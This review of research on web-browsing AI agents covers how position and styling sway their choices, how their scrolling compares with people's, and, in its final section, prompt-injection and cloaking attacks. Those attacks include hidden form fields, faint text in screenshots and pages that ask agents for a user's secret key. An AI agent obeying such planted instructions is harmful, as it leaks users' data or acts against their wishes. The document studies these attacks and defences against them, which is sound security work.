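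## Experiments that change position and appearance

Adding a label or hidden text to a page gives an agent new information. To test whether position and appearance matter on their own, researchers keep the words the same and change only where an item appears or how it looks.

If an agent never picks a refurbished kettle at the bottom of a page, it may not have scrolled far enough to receive the offer. It may have received the offer but given it little weight because of its position. Or it may have compared the kettles and preferred another one. The click counts would be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart depends on how the test is designed.

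### Forty-eight versions of one item

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used saved copies of five real pages: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news on NPR. They restyled the first item on each page with CSS but kept its text. The 48 variants changed the item's background, text colour, typeface, text size, sharpness, place in the list or card size (the card is the box holding its photograph and text). Some moved it to another area, such as the header or sidebar.

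All four agents worked from screenshots alone. One was OpenAI's CUA, and the others ran on small open models: UI-TARS 7B, GLM-4.1V-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each agent started at the top of the page with a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide and 1,200 high, and each scroll moved the view by 600 pixels, so seeing all of a 6,000-pixel page would take eight scrolls. Each agent had instructions to choose the best laptop, hotel or article, but also to decide once it found a good option, which encourages stopping early.

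Yu and colleagues ran each variant 50 times and counted how often the agent clicked inside the item's box. They measured influence as the difference between this count and the count for the original page. They also had another model, Qwen3-14B, check whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned the item.

The table shows CUA's average rates, but the p-values cover all four agents. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

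| Change to the first item | CUA clicked it | CUA mentioned it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 64.8% | |
| Orange background | 49.6% | 66.8% | 0.0008 |
| Text at 22 pixels | 44.0% | 73.0% | 0.031 |
| Photograph blurred by 1 pixel | 23.3% | 58.8% | 0.21 |
| Moved to the header | 19.0% | 40.0% | 0.74 |
| Whole card blurred by 1 pixel | 6.4% | 36.4% | 0.0002 |
| Moved to the sidebar | 5.5% | 45.0% | 0.28 |
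| Moved to the end of the list | 0.8% | 14.8% | 0.0003 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that background colour, card size, position and the sharpness of the whole card have a strong influence, while typeface, text colour and the sharpness of the photograph have little. Their p-values support only part of this conclusion. With 48 variants, two or three would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. If the threshold is divided by 48 to allow for this, only the orange background, the slightly blurred card and the last position still pass.

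The evidence on card size is weaker than the conclusion implies. Making the card 50% larger raised Qwen's click rate from 32% to 68%, but the p-value across all agents was 0.08. A bigger card may also push other cards off the first screen, and part of the gain would then come from hiding them.

Text size has lower p-values than card size (0.023 at 24 pixels), but the 24-pixel setting enlarged eBay's 14-pixel text and shrank NPR's 28.8-pixel headline.

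The p-value for the sidebar looks odd, because clicks there fell for all four agents. Some variants didn't apply on every site, so the test may have had few pages to compare. If so, the sidebar average also comes from a different set of pages than the average for the original version. The drop fits the news-site experiment, in which no agent clicked a side banner.

Colour didn't always raise clicks either. The seven main background colours raised them by 11.7 percentage points on average, but one shade of purple raised CUA's rate from 36.4% to 44.5% while cutting GLM's from 28% to 6%, perhaps because GLM had trouble reading the text on it. A site that highlights one hotel may be recommending it, so an agent that prefers the orange card could be treating the colour as information.

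### When the item moves to the end

In the colour tests, the item stayed at the top of the list, where the agents started, so a failure to scroll can't explain a change in clicks. The item's wording and the other items also stayed the same, so the agents must have weighed the item differently or found it easier or harder to read.

Moving the item to the end is different, because the agent then has to scroll to receive it.

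| Agent | Clicked: original place | Clicked: last place | Mentioned: original place | Mentioned: last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CUA | 36.4% | 0.8% | 64.8% | 14.8% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 11.1% | 55.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 12.0% | 55.0% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0% | 3.0% | 41.4% | 32.7% |

CUA's mentions fell by 50 points, so it probably stopped before the end in many runs. GLM's mentions fell by only nine points, but its clicks nearly disappeared. It seems to have reached the item fairly often and then chosen something else.

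However, the mentions only roughly indicate what an agent noticed. The prompt required agents to describe every item on the screen, so an agent may have mentioned an item only because it was listing everything. A missing mention doesn't prove that the agent overlooked the item. When the item had a green background, GLM clicked it in 77% of runs but mentioned it in only 39.8%, so in at least 37% of runs it clicked an item that the judging model didn't find in its reasoning. A log of the furthest point each agent reached would show more directly whether it failed to scroll to an item or passed it over.

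### A shop that shuffles its products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) removes scrolling from the test by giving the agent a single screenshot of a mock shop with all eight products in two rows of four. The agent's task is to find a good product of a given kind, such as toothpaste or a stapler, for a person with no particular requirements.

The shop shuffled the products for each trial, with 500 arrangements in each of eight categories. It also randomized prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, and which products carried labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2025, with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

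Shuffling lets researchers calculate the effect of position from purchases. If the kettle shop had eight kettles in the same layout and the agent visited 800 times, each kettle would stand in each slot about 100 times, so every slot would hold the same mix of good and bad kettles over the whole test. If position made no difference, each slot would account for about 100 purchases, or 12.5%.

Suppose the agent buys from the second slot of the top row 216 times (27%) and from the bottom right slot 36 times (4.5%). Shuffling put the same kettles in both slots, so the gap of 22.5 percentage points, a ratio of six to one, is the effect of position. Without shuffling, the gap might have arisen because the shop put its best kettle in the top row.

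*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* estimates this with a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives each product a score, U, from its slot, price, rating and other features. It then turns the eight scores into probabilities:

```
P(product j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + ... + exp(U_8)]
```

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score and the second column adds 0.557, for a total of 1.781. The bottom right slot is the baseline and adds nothing. Since exp(1.781) is about 5.9, the invented kettle counts are close to Claude's real behaviour. The next table applies the same calculation to every slot, using the published coefficients for eight otherwise identical products.

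| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

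All three favoured the top row, but not the same slot within it. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the top left corner, which Claude chose less often than any other slot in that row, so no single position is the best one for a shop to sell.

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top affected Claude's choices about as much as a 113% difference in price. On that estimate, Claude would be as likely to buy a kettle for $62 in the top row as the same kettle for $29 in the bottom row. The equivalent price difference was 91% for GPT-4.1 but only 17% for Gemini. These figures are slight extrapolations, since the random price changes rarely doubled a price.

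Labels also affected which products were selected. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" label raised the chance to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

The raw shares can mislead in two ways. If one kettle were so good that the agent always bought it, every slot would get 12.5% of purchases and position would seem irrelevant. The logit reduces this problem by estimating each product's own appeal. An even split between two products can also mislead. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers influence AI shoppers, points out that an agent that always picks the first product produces the same split, because shuffling puts each product first equally often. Tests should therefore report choices by slot as well as by product.

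### What remains when everything is in view

The remaining explanations for the slot differences are that the models gave some slots more weight or that they read some parts of the image better than others. Failing to scroll can't explain the differences, because all eight products were in the screenshot. A preference for a particular product can't either, because the products moved between slots.

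In another set of tests, eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating, so an agent had no good reason to choose any other. With a 10% discount, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always bought the cheaper listing, and GPT-4.1 failed to do so in 1.2% of trials. Even with a 1% discount, Claude failed in only 0.5% of trials, so it could evidently read prices in the image.

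Choosing the best listing was harder when its advantage was a rating 0.1 higher. Claude chose a worse listing in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini made no mistakes. Across the tests, the models sometimes described all eight products as identical, which suggests they misread the page. In other cases they identified the best listing but bought another, occasionally dismissing a lower price as a display error. There they seem to have read the page correctly but weighed the information badly, though a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its choice.

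The position effects also appeared when the agents received the products as a list of structured text without images, so poor image perception can't fully explain them. Claude was about 7.5 times as likely to choose the first product as the last, other things being equal. The ratio was 2.9 for GPT-4.1, while Gemini preferred the third product.

In the text version, product 1 is always first in the list, so a preference for the number 1 looks the same as a preference for first place. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) raises this problem for pictures of shelves with labelled products, and its test separates the order of the labels from the position in the image. The distinction also matters for screenshots with numbered boxes. Numbering the products out of order would show whether the agent follows the number or the position.

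### Changes between versions and prompts

A position effect can change when a company updates its model. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study, and the effect of being in the top row changed from negative to positive. The coefficients imply that, if all the products were identical, the top row would get 48% of purchases with the preview and 64% with the released version. The product chosen most often also changed in some categories, although the catalogue was the same.

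A model could behave differently over time under the same name. When the team repeated the main test in late September 2025, the top row's implied share had risen from 59% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The top row's implied share fell from 78% to 74% for Claude, from 75% to 73% for GPT-4.1 and from 66% to 60% for Gemini. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* calls Claude's change statistically insignificant, but the published standard errors suggest it is significant, because the coefficient fell by 0.21, more than three times the uncertainty in the difference.

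Adding that the user was price sensitive helped more, reducing the top row's share to about 65% for Claude and GPT-4.1 and 45% for Gemini. Position seems to matter most when an agent has little other information to base its choice on. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found the same when models chose between software tools described in text. When two listings were neutral, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in only 21%. The shop's layout therefore has more influence when a user asks for "a good kettle" than when they ask for the cheapest steel kettle that holds a litre.

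The models in the mock-shop study are now old. A later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, includes Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and again reports position effects that differ across models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) tested newer models by asking them to choose between two short text options, then swapping the order. The winner changed in 18.8% of pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. The options were not web pages, and many of the choices may have been close, so these figures can't be used to predict how either model would shop. They are still a reason not to assume that newer models are free of position effects.

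### Where a comparison with people is possible

Yu and colleagues liken their agents' preference for early items to the F-pattern and banner blindness in people. The direction is similar, but the human findings come from studies of where people look, while the agent figures count clicks. No people used the altered pages, so the claim that people cope better with blur also rests on separate research into human vision.

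The agents' first image of a page was 1200 pixels high, while Chartbeat put the fold (the bottom of the screen before scrolling) at about 700 pixels for human visitors. Without scrolling, an agent would therefore have received more of the page than a typical human visitor.

In the mock shop, the AI agents matched people most closely in their response to price. The three models' price coefficients, from −1.6 to −2.2, can be read roughly as the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price, and are similar to estimates for individual brands among human shoppers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* gives no equivalent human figure for the effect of position. It cites studies in which ranking also affected people's choices, but cautions that the designs differ.

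Human data also mix items that people saw and passed over with items they never saw. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) measured how strongly a distinctive appearance was associated with the outcome of product searches. The coefficient was 0.0040 across all the products returned, but 0.0236 among the top five, which shoppers were much more likely to have had on their screens. Yu and colleagues restyled only the first item on each page, so products near the top would be the fairer human comparison for their colour results.

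A fair comparison of position effects would give people and agents the same page of shuffled products and count purchases by slot. If all the products fitted on one screen, differences in scrolling couldn't affect the result. Repeating the test on a longer page, and recording how far each person or agent scrolled, could then show how many choices were lost because the product never came into view.

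## Recordings of people and agents doing the same tasks

Three studies from 2026 recorded people and agents doing the same tasks, though not with shuffled products. Their evidence consists of scrolling, clicks, pointer movements and key presses, because none of them tracked people's eyes or set out to measure reading.

### Seven agents and 56 students

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop for keyboards and take part in a forum. They ran seven agents on it for 1,000 trials each: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude's Chrome extension, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Skyvern (version 0.2.23) and Browser Use (version 0.9.2). They don't give versions for the other five or name the model behind any of the seven.

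The human visitors were 56 students, who did each task three times on their own computers. That should make 504 recordings, but Wang and colleagues report 546 and don't explain the difference.

The flight task was a multi-page form. In the shop, visitors had to search for keyboards, filter for those under $50 and add the first three results to the cart. In the forum, they had to read a thread about AI chatbots and post a summary. All seven agents completed all three tasks, usually within three minutes.

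A script on the site logged how the page moved. People can scroll smoothly, but the agents always moved the page in separate jumps, which took two forms.

| Visitor | How the page moved | What this suggests about input |
|---|---|---|
| Skyvern, Manus | Instant jumps, often to the same positions | Page structure, including parts outside the viewport |
| Atlas, Claude, Comet, ChatGPT Agent | Several shorter bursts | One viewport at a time |
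| Browser Use | Both | Both |
| Students | Longer and more varied scrolling than most agents | One viewport at a time |

Wang and colleagues believe that an agent jumps straight to an element when it can locate that element through the DOM. They interpret the shorter bursts as exploration, in which the agent looks at one view, moves down and looks again.

The students scrolled for longer and further than most agents. The effect sizes were 0.67 for duration and 0.39 for distance. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen student measurement would exceed a randomly chosen agent measurement about 84% of the time for duration and 70% for distance. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, with higher averages than the students on both. The students' scrolling times also varied more than any agent's. Some students may have read the forum thread carefully while others skimmed it, but the logs aren't enough to confirm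 this.

ChatGPT Agent's long scrolls may be due to the unusually large text in its browser, measured in pixels, which makes the same thread longer. Wang and colleagues suggest the text may be enlarged to make it more readable. Screen height also affects scrolling. Manus reported a screen 1,100 pixels high, while Atlas, Claude and Browser Use reported 900 pixels on a Mac, and the students used whatever screens they had.

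The tasks also gave visitors little reason to read. Visitors who had to buy the first three keyboards could ignore the others, and the students knew the site by the third repetition. Only the forum task required much reading.

### Why scrolling is indirect evidence of reading

Suppose a log of the camp-kettle page shows an instant jump of 3,000 pixels and then a click on "See this offer". Most likely, the agent's observation included the link and the model chose it by its reference. Playwright can then automatically scroll the link into view before clicking it. Wang and colleagues say this automatic scrolling probably explains Skyvern's jumps.

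The jump would then show that the harness could act on something outside the viewport, but not whether the model had received the reviews in between or only a list of links and buttons. A harness might also scroll down the page on its own to take several screenshots, in which case the log would contain jumps even though the model was working from screenshots.

Short bursts are at least as hard to interpret. A hybrid agent may already have the text and scroll only to get a picture or to load more of an endless feed. So we can't tell from the bursts what Atlas or Comet reads. OpenAI says Atlas uses ARIA tags, and the 2025 attack on Comet suggests its model received page text. Both agents could receive text from beyond the viewport and still scroll through the page in steps.

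If the log shows no scrolling, the agent may have received the whole page as text or stopped after the first screenful.

The connection is closer for sighted people, because they can't read text that never appears in the window. But a student who stopped at a long comment may have been reading it or checking a phone.

An agent's actions can also change while its input presumably stays the same. Claude normally filled in text fields directly, without key presses, but it switched to key presses in the forum task, where the prompt asked the agents to type instead of pasting. A prompt or a change to the harness might similarly alter how an agent scrolls.

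The forum task could have provided more direct evidence. If an agent's summary mentioned a comment that had never been in its viewport, the agent must have received it some other way, most likely as text. Wang and colleagues analysed how the agents entered their summaries but not which comments the summaries covered.

### A hidden button and a quiz

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on pages designed to bring out differences in how agents read and act. Browser Use, Skyvern and AutoGen, an open-source framework, all ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The other three were screenshot-based agents: Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 5, Google's on Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers prompted each agent to visit seven pages in order and perform one short, natural interaction on each.

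On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. AutoGen and Browser Use were the only agents that clicked it. Both receive information about the page's structure, which may have included the button before it appeared on the screen. An agent with only a screenshot would have had to move the pointer over the panel to find the button.

Skyvern complicates this explanation. According to Kang and colleagues, it takes a screenshot and extracts a short list of interactive elements from the DOM, yet it didn't click the button. Its harness may have left the button out of the list because it was invisible, or the model may have chosen another interaction, which the prompt allowed. Kang and colleagues don't say how often AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button, or whether they moved the pointer over the panel first.

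The description of Skyvern as a hybrid agent helps explain its scrolling in the other study. A hybrid agent can jump to an element because its harness has the element's place in the DOM, even if the model also receives a screenshot. The jumps are evidence that Skyvern has access to page structure, but they don't show that it is a text-only agent.

In Wang and colleagues' recordings, every agent's pointer jumped to where it clicked, while the students' pointers moved continuously. A person moving the pointer to another link may accidentally reveal a button that appears only when the pointer crosses a panel, but an agent whose pointer jumps over the panel won't.

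Kang and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they measured more than 150 pixels of pointer movement for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on a page with a form. However, they describe the movement as going from one click to the next. If they added up the distances between clicks, the pointer may still have jumped.

The studies' results differ more clearly for typing. ChatGPT Agent pasted text on Wang and colleagues' site, while the ChatGPT agent in the other study typed it one character at a time. Skyvern produced key presses in the first study but none in the second. Different versions or settings probably explain these differences, so the scrolling patterns may not hold for every version of these products.

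Another page, a quiz, was a better test of which information an agent follows, because its answer buttons had IDs in the code that didn't match the words on them, much like the misleading labels in Merj's test. But Kang and colleagues don't report each agent's answers, so the quiz adds nothing to Merj's result. They recorded 30 people on the same pages but say almost nothing about what those people did, and they don't compare how the agents scrolled.

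An agent can fail to respond to something for reasons unrelated to how it reads. The last page tested whether agents would wait for a delayed message, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped that page in all 30 runs. Kang and colleagues suggest that these agents planned their route in advance and left out the last page, in which case they missed the message because they never opened the page.

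### Sighted and blind people on everyday tasks

In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 tasks on Windows computers. They then gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. One advantage of the study is that the researchers knew what the model received, which was screenshots of the desktop. They were also interested in whether blind people could follow and supervise such agents.

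Only 12 of the 60 tasks are browsing tasks, and about six others use a website at some point. The rest are tasks such as making a chart in Excel or dimming the screen. Some of the 12, such as bookmarking Facebook or changing the default search engine, depend more on the browser than on the page. The task most like the kettle example is to search Walmart's site for a frying pan that measures exactly 10 inches and add it to the cart.

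Claude attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the default condition, it could use a mouse and keyboard and received the full screen. In the second, it could use only the keyboard. In the third, it could use both but received a view magnified to 150%.

| | All tasks completed | Browsing tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99.1% | 100% | 92 seconds |
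| Blind and low-vision people | 84.6% | 92.7% | 211 seconds |
| Claude, default | 78.3% | 83.3% | 325 seconds |
| Claude, keyboard only | 41.7% | 50% | 651 seconds |
| Claude, magnified view | 28.3% | 8.3% | 1,072 seconds |

Claude's default result on the browsing tasks was 10 successes out of 12. One more success would have raised it to 91.7%, about the same as the blind and low-vision group, so the study is too small to show which of the two does better on the web. Claude took longer on average than either group, but it had a limit of 50 steps instead of the roughly eight minutes people had.

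The difference in task times between the two groups of people may partly reflect the setup. All the blind and low-vision participants used the team's laptops through a remote connection, while five of the eight sighted participants took part in person. The team found in a check beforehand that connection delays didn't meaningfully affect use. But two blind or low-vision participants tried personal shortcuts that didn't work on the team's laptops, which added extra steps.

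The keyboard-only condition was meant to approximate the use of a screen reader, but we can learn little from it about reading through one, because Claude still received full screenshots. The screen reader NVDA was running, but Claude got neither its speech nor the accessibility tree. The main change was to the actions Claude could take, and the number of tasks it completed fell from 47 to 25. The instructions also differed. A shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the drop, since Claude had twice as many in this condition. Evidently, an agent can do much worse with the same kind of screenshots when it has fewer ways to act.

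Magnification did change what Claude received, because a screen at 150% shows only about 44% of the area it normally shows, and Claude had to move the view to see the rest. Claude completed one of the 12 browsing tasks. Its overall completion rate of 28.3% is less certain, because one passage in the paper could mean that it completed only two of the 60 tasks under magnification.

Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, completed 20% of the tasks in the default condition and none in the other two. With the magnified view, it kept giving click positions for the full screen instead of the magnified part. Resized screenshots can cause the same kind of error.

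### Gaps in perception, cognition and action

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues group Claude's difficulties into three gaps. A perception gap arises when an agent doesn't receive a signal that a person would. In the keyboard-only condition, Claude didn't receive NVDA's announcements of dialogs or status changes, so it often acted at the wrong moment.

In a cognitive gap, the agent loses track of the task or of where things are. With the magnified view, Claude sometimes got stuck in one part of the screen because it couldn't work out which direction its target was in.

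An action gap means the agent fails to carry out a step properly. In one magnified run, the correct folder was already visible, but Claude typed the folder's path into the address bar again, failed to open it and gave up.

The same failure can fit more than one gap. Under all three conditions, Claude often completed every step except the last one, such as clicking "Save" when exporting a PDF. It may have overlooked the button, treated the task as finished or failed to press the button. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues suggest replaying identical plans with and without the extra signals from assistive software to help separate perception failures from action failures. They also gave the keyboard-only agent a list of useful shortcuts, but this helped only a little, so a lack of information about shortcuts probably wasn't the main problem.

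People were better at checking whether an action had worked. Blind and low-vision participants waited for the screen reader to finish, listened for messages such as "Saved" or "Added to cart", and often repeated an action to confirm the result. Sighted participants rarely repeated an action because they could see its effect immediately. In the keyboard-only condition, Claude had instructions to take a screenshot before and after every action, yet it often stopped without the final confirmation. Those screenshots would have shown that a "Saved" message was missing, so many of these failures were probably not caused by a lack of input.

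### How much people differ from one another

Averages hide large differences between people who use the same kind of input. On one web task, a blind participant who relied on search shortcuts took 64 actions and 237 seconds. Another, who moved through the page in small steps, took 77 actions but only 77 seconds.

The sighted participants scrolled 13.5 times per task on average. Claude scrolled less in the default condition, though Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues give two different figures, 6.3 and 2.8 times per task. The counts for people and Claude may not be comparable, since one turn of a mouse wheel can register as several scrolls, while an agent may cover the same distance in one. The sighted participants also varied widely, with one averaging 2.3 scrolls per task and another 44.9.

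The same two people also approached the frying-pan task differently. The first typed a search and used the filters, finishing in 40 actions and 35 seconds. The second browsed and scrolled through the site, taking 291 actions and 94 seconds. Both worked from the picture on the screen, so an agent that scrolls less than the average person isn't necessarily reading the page as text.

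## Attack tests on content that people do not see

The kettle page's off-screen delivery line is harmless, but an attacker who can add text to a page could hide instructions in the same way. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's content together and has to determine which instructions to follow. Iqbal compares the agent to a "confused deputy", a program that uses its owner's authority for someone who has none. An agent that follows the hidden instructions can send emails or press buttons, often in a browser where the user is already logged in.

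An injection doesn't have to be hidden. Hiding it mainly stops the user, the site's owner or another visitor from spotting it.

### Text that only the agent receives

Text in the page's structure can reach text-based and hybrid agents even if it never appears on the screen. Iqbal built a checkout page to show how an attacker could use this. The shop embeds a payment company's card form. The browser's same-origin policy, which keeps one site's code from reading another site's content, prevents the company from seeing the cart's contents. The company adds a field outside the visible area and uses its placeholder text to request the names of the items. When the user asked the agent to pay, a conventional text-based planner filled in the card details and typed both item names into the hidden field.

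A screenshot wouldn't have shown the field. A harness that leaves out embedded pages from other sites, as Browser Use does by default, would also have hidden the field from the model, but then the agent couldn't have filled in the card details.

The same weakness affects real products. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington test of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

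Instructions can also be hidden in screenshots, because a model may be able to read text that is too faint for a person to notice. Chaikin and Sahib, at Brave, found this weakness in Perplexity's Comet on 1 October 2025 and described it in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask a question about it. The Brave team put instructions in an image, in a colour close to the background. Comet extracted the text and passed it to its model without separating it from the user's question, and the instructions could then direct the browser's tools.

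Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used text-recognition software but couldn't confirm it. They demonstrated the attack but didn't report a success rate, and they work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. The attack also required the user to take the screenshot. The demonstration shows that a deployed product had this weakness in October 2025, but not that agents often read faint text in the screenshots they take themselves.

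Another browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions in tests but followed visible ones. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask Fellou to open the attacker's page.

### Pages served only to agents

A site can also send agents a different page from the one it sends people. This practice, called cloaking, is older than browsing agents. According to *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), dishonest sites have long used cloaking to show search engines a version written to rank well, or to show security scanners a harmless page while sending people a phishing page.

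The site first has to recognise the agent. Some agents identify themselves, and others leave traces of the software that controls the browser. Kang and colleagues built a system that tells agents apart by the timing of requests, two layers of the network connection and behaviour on the page. It runs entirely on the website's side. Even if an agent moved its pointer like a person, the site could still recognise it by other signals.

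Cloaking affects text-based, screenshot-based and hybrid agents alike, because the server sends the agent a different page from the one it sends people. A screenshot therefore shows the wrong page too.

For *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), SPLX, a company that sells AI security, invented a job and five candidates, each with a résumé on a separate web page. Four of the pages were the same for every visitor, but the fifth gave AI visitors a version with grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. With the résumés that people would see, she scored 26 and came last.

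The other four candidates received the same scores both times, so the doctored résumé probably caused the change. But SPLX gave the model the human versions as local files instead of web pages, and doesn't report how many times it ran the test.

The doctored résumé contained no instructions. Atlas seems to have read it correctly and scored its contents, and a recruiter who received the same version might have ranked the candidate first too. Former colleagues might see an applicant's exaggerations on a public résumé, but cloaking removes that risk.

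Zychlinski tested a version in which human visitors to an internal website saw ordinary technical documentation, while an agent saw a request to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. After sending the key, the agent would receive the documentation, so the user would see a normal result. The attack succeeded with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials for each model. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool that can run commands on the user's computer, so the result may not apply to a browsing agent without that access.

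One possible defence is to fetch the page again as an ordinary visitor and compare the two versions. This could catch crude cloaking, but it would raise false alarms, since many legitimate pages change their ads, prices or recommendations between visits.

### Pages that change before the click

Even when an agent receives the same page as a person, the page can change in the seconds between the agent's observation and its action. The drifting pop-up in *OSWorld 2.0* was only a practical problem, but a hostile site could time such a change deliberately.

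Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, borrow a term from operating-system security for this weakness: time of check to time of use. They write the condition as follows:

```
s_c ≠ s_u   and   Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)
```

Here s_c is the state of the page when the agent looks, s_u is its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. A new review at the bottom of the kettle page changes the state but not what a click on the basket button does, while an advertisement that slides over the button changes both the state and the effect of the click.

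One study tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built cases and five real websites. Only three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use) resisted changes to the layout.

| Change after the agent looked | Three agents that resisted layout changes | Other seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as a pop-up over a link | Failed 0 of 5 cases | Failed 5 of 5 cases |
| Data, such as a new price | Failed 7 of 7 cases | Failed 7 of 7 cases |
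| Expiry, such as a login code running out | Failed 2 of 2 cases | Failed 2 of 2 cases |

When the layout changed, how an agent clicked mattered more than the type of input it used. Agents that chose an element by its reference either clicked the right one or failed because the element was gone, while agents that clicked at a position hit whatever was there after the change. Midscene, for example, reads page structure but clicks at positions, and it failed all five layout cases.

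A reference to a button doesn't help when the button stays the same but the consequences of clicking it change. In one case, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. The agent saw a price of $500, but the price rose to $700 before the agent clicked. This kind of change can mislead an agent without any persuasive text on the page.

The expiry cases are less alarming. An agent that takes too long to enter a login code fails to log in, but this doesn't lead it to buy or reveal anything.

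Jiang and colleagues argue that people easily notice and avoid such changes. This seems plausible for a price that changed five seconds ago, but people also accidentally click on ads that load late and push the page down. The study didn't test people, so it can't show how much better they would do.

The proposed defence monitors the page while the model generates its next action. If a relevant element, label or size changes, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. In tests on a sample agent from OpenAI, with ten runs of each of 14 cases, the attacks succeeded in every case without this check and in none with it. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and reduced the period in which a change could go unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

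However, the 0% measures only whether the check prevented wrong actions, so an agent that stopped whenever anything moved would get the same score without completing its tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as refreshed ads, can make the agent pause, so the check may be much less convenient on a busy shop page than its low running time suggests.

### Who wrote which part of the page

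A shopper has some clues about who is responsible for each part of a page, because ads often look different from the rest and the address bar shows which site they are on. Iqbal points out that flattening a page into text removes these clues. An ad's "Buy now" link and the shop's own checkout button become two lines in the same list. A screenshot keeps their appearance, but one of the viewport alone leaves out the address bar.

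Browser data on where an element came from is often misleading, so having the harness check each element's origin is not a reliable remedy. Sites load scripts from advertisers, chat services and other third parties, and when one of these scripts adds a button directly to the page, the browser treats the button as the site's own.

In September 2026, Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element on the landing pages of 1,270 websites. The browser's usual method wrongly attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. It made this mistake at least once on 86% of the pages, and for 90.3% of the third-party elements that accept typed text.

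The 58.7% probably overstates how much of a page outsiders wrote. It includes elements that the site created and a third party only altered, even if the change only made a script respond to clicks. It also counts some companies' own second domains, such as travel-assets.com on Vrbo, as third parties. But elements that third-party scripts created inside the site's own page made up over a third of all third-party elements on the average page.

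People can't see who wrote these elements either. If an advertiser's script adds a button in the site's colours, the button looks like the site's own to both shoppers and screenshot-based agents. Visual clues help only when third-party content looks different from the site's own content.

### Showing the model one element at a time

Iqbal's solution, INTACT, changes what the model receives. The harness splits the page into chunks, and the model picks the one where the task can best be done. The harness then shows it that chunk one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of the steps so far. The model decides whether the task needs that element and what to do with it. It can't choose an action on any other element, and the harness asks the user before acting on a third-party element. An attacker's text can still influence which chunk the model picks. This may make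 the task fail, but it doesn't expand what the agent is allowed to do.

Suppose a page of insurance quotes includes a note telling AI assistants to open insurer B's quote instead of insurer A's. A model that reads the whole page can obey the note by clicking insurer B's link. With INTACT, the model's decision about the note can affect only the note, which has nothing to click. When the model later reaches insurer B's link, the note is no longer in its input.

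Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages. A conventional planner that received the whole page followed 797 of the attacks (73.1%). With INTACT, 140 attacks (12.8%) got past the planner, and each could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

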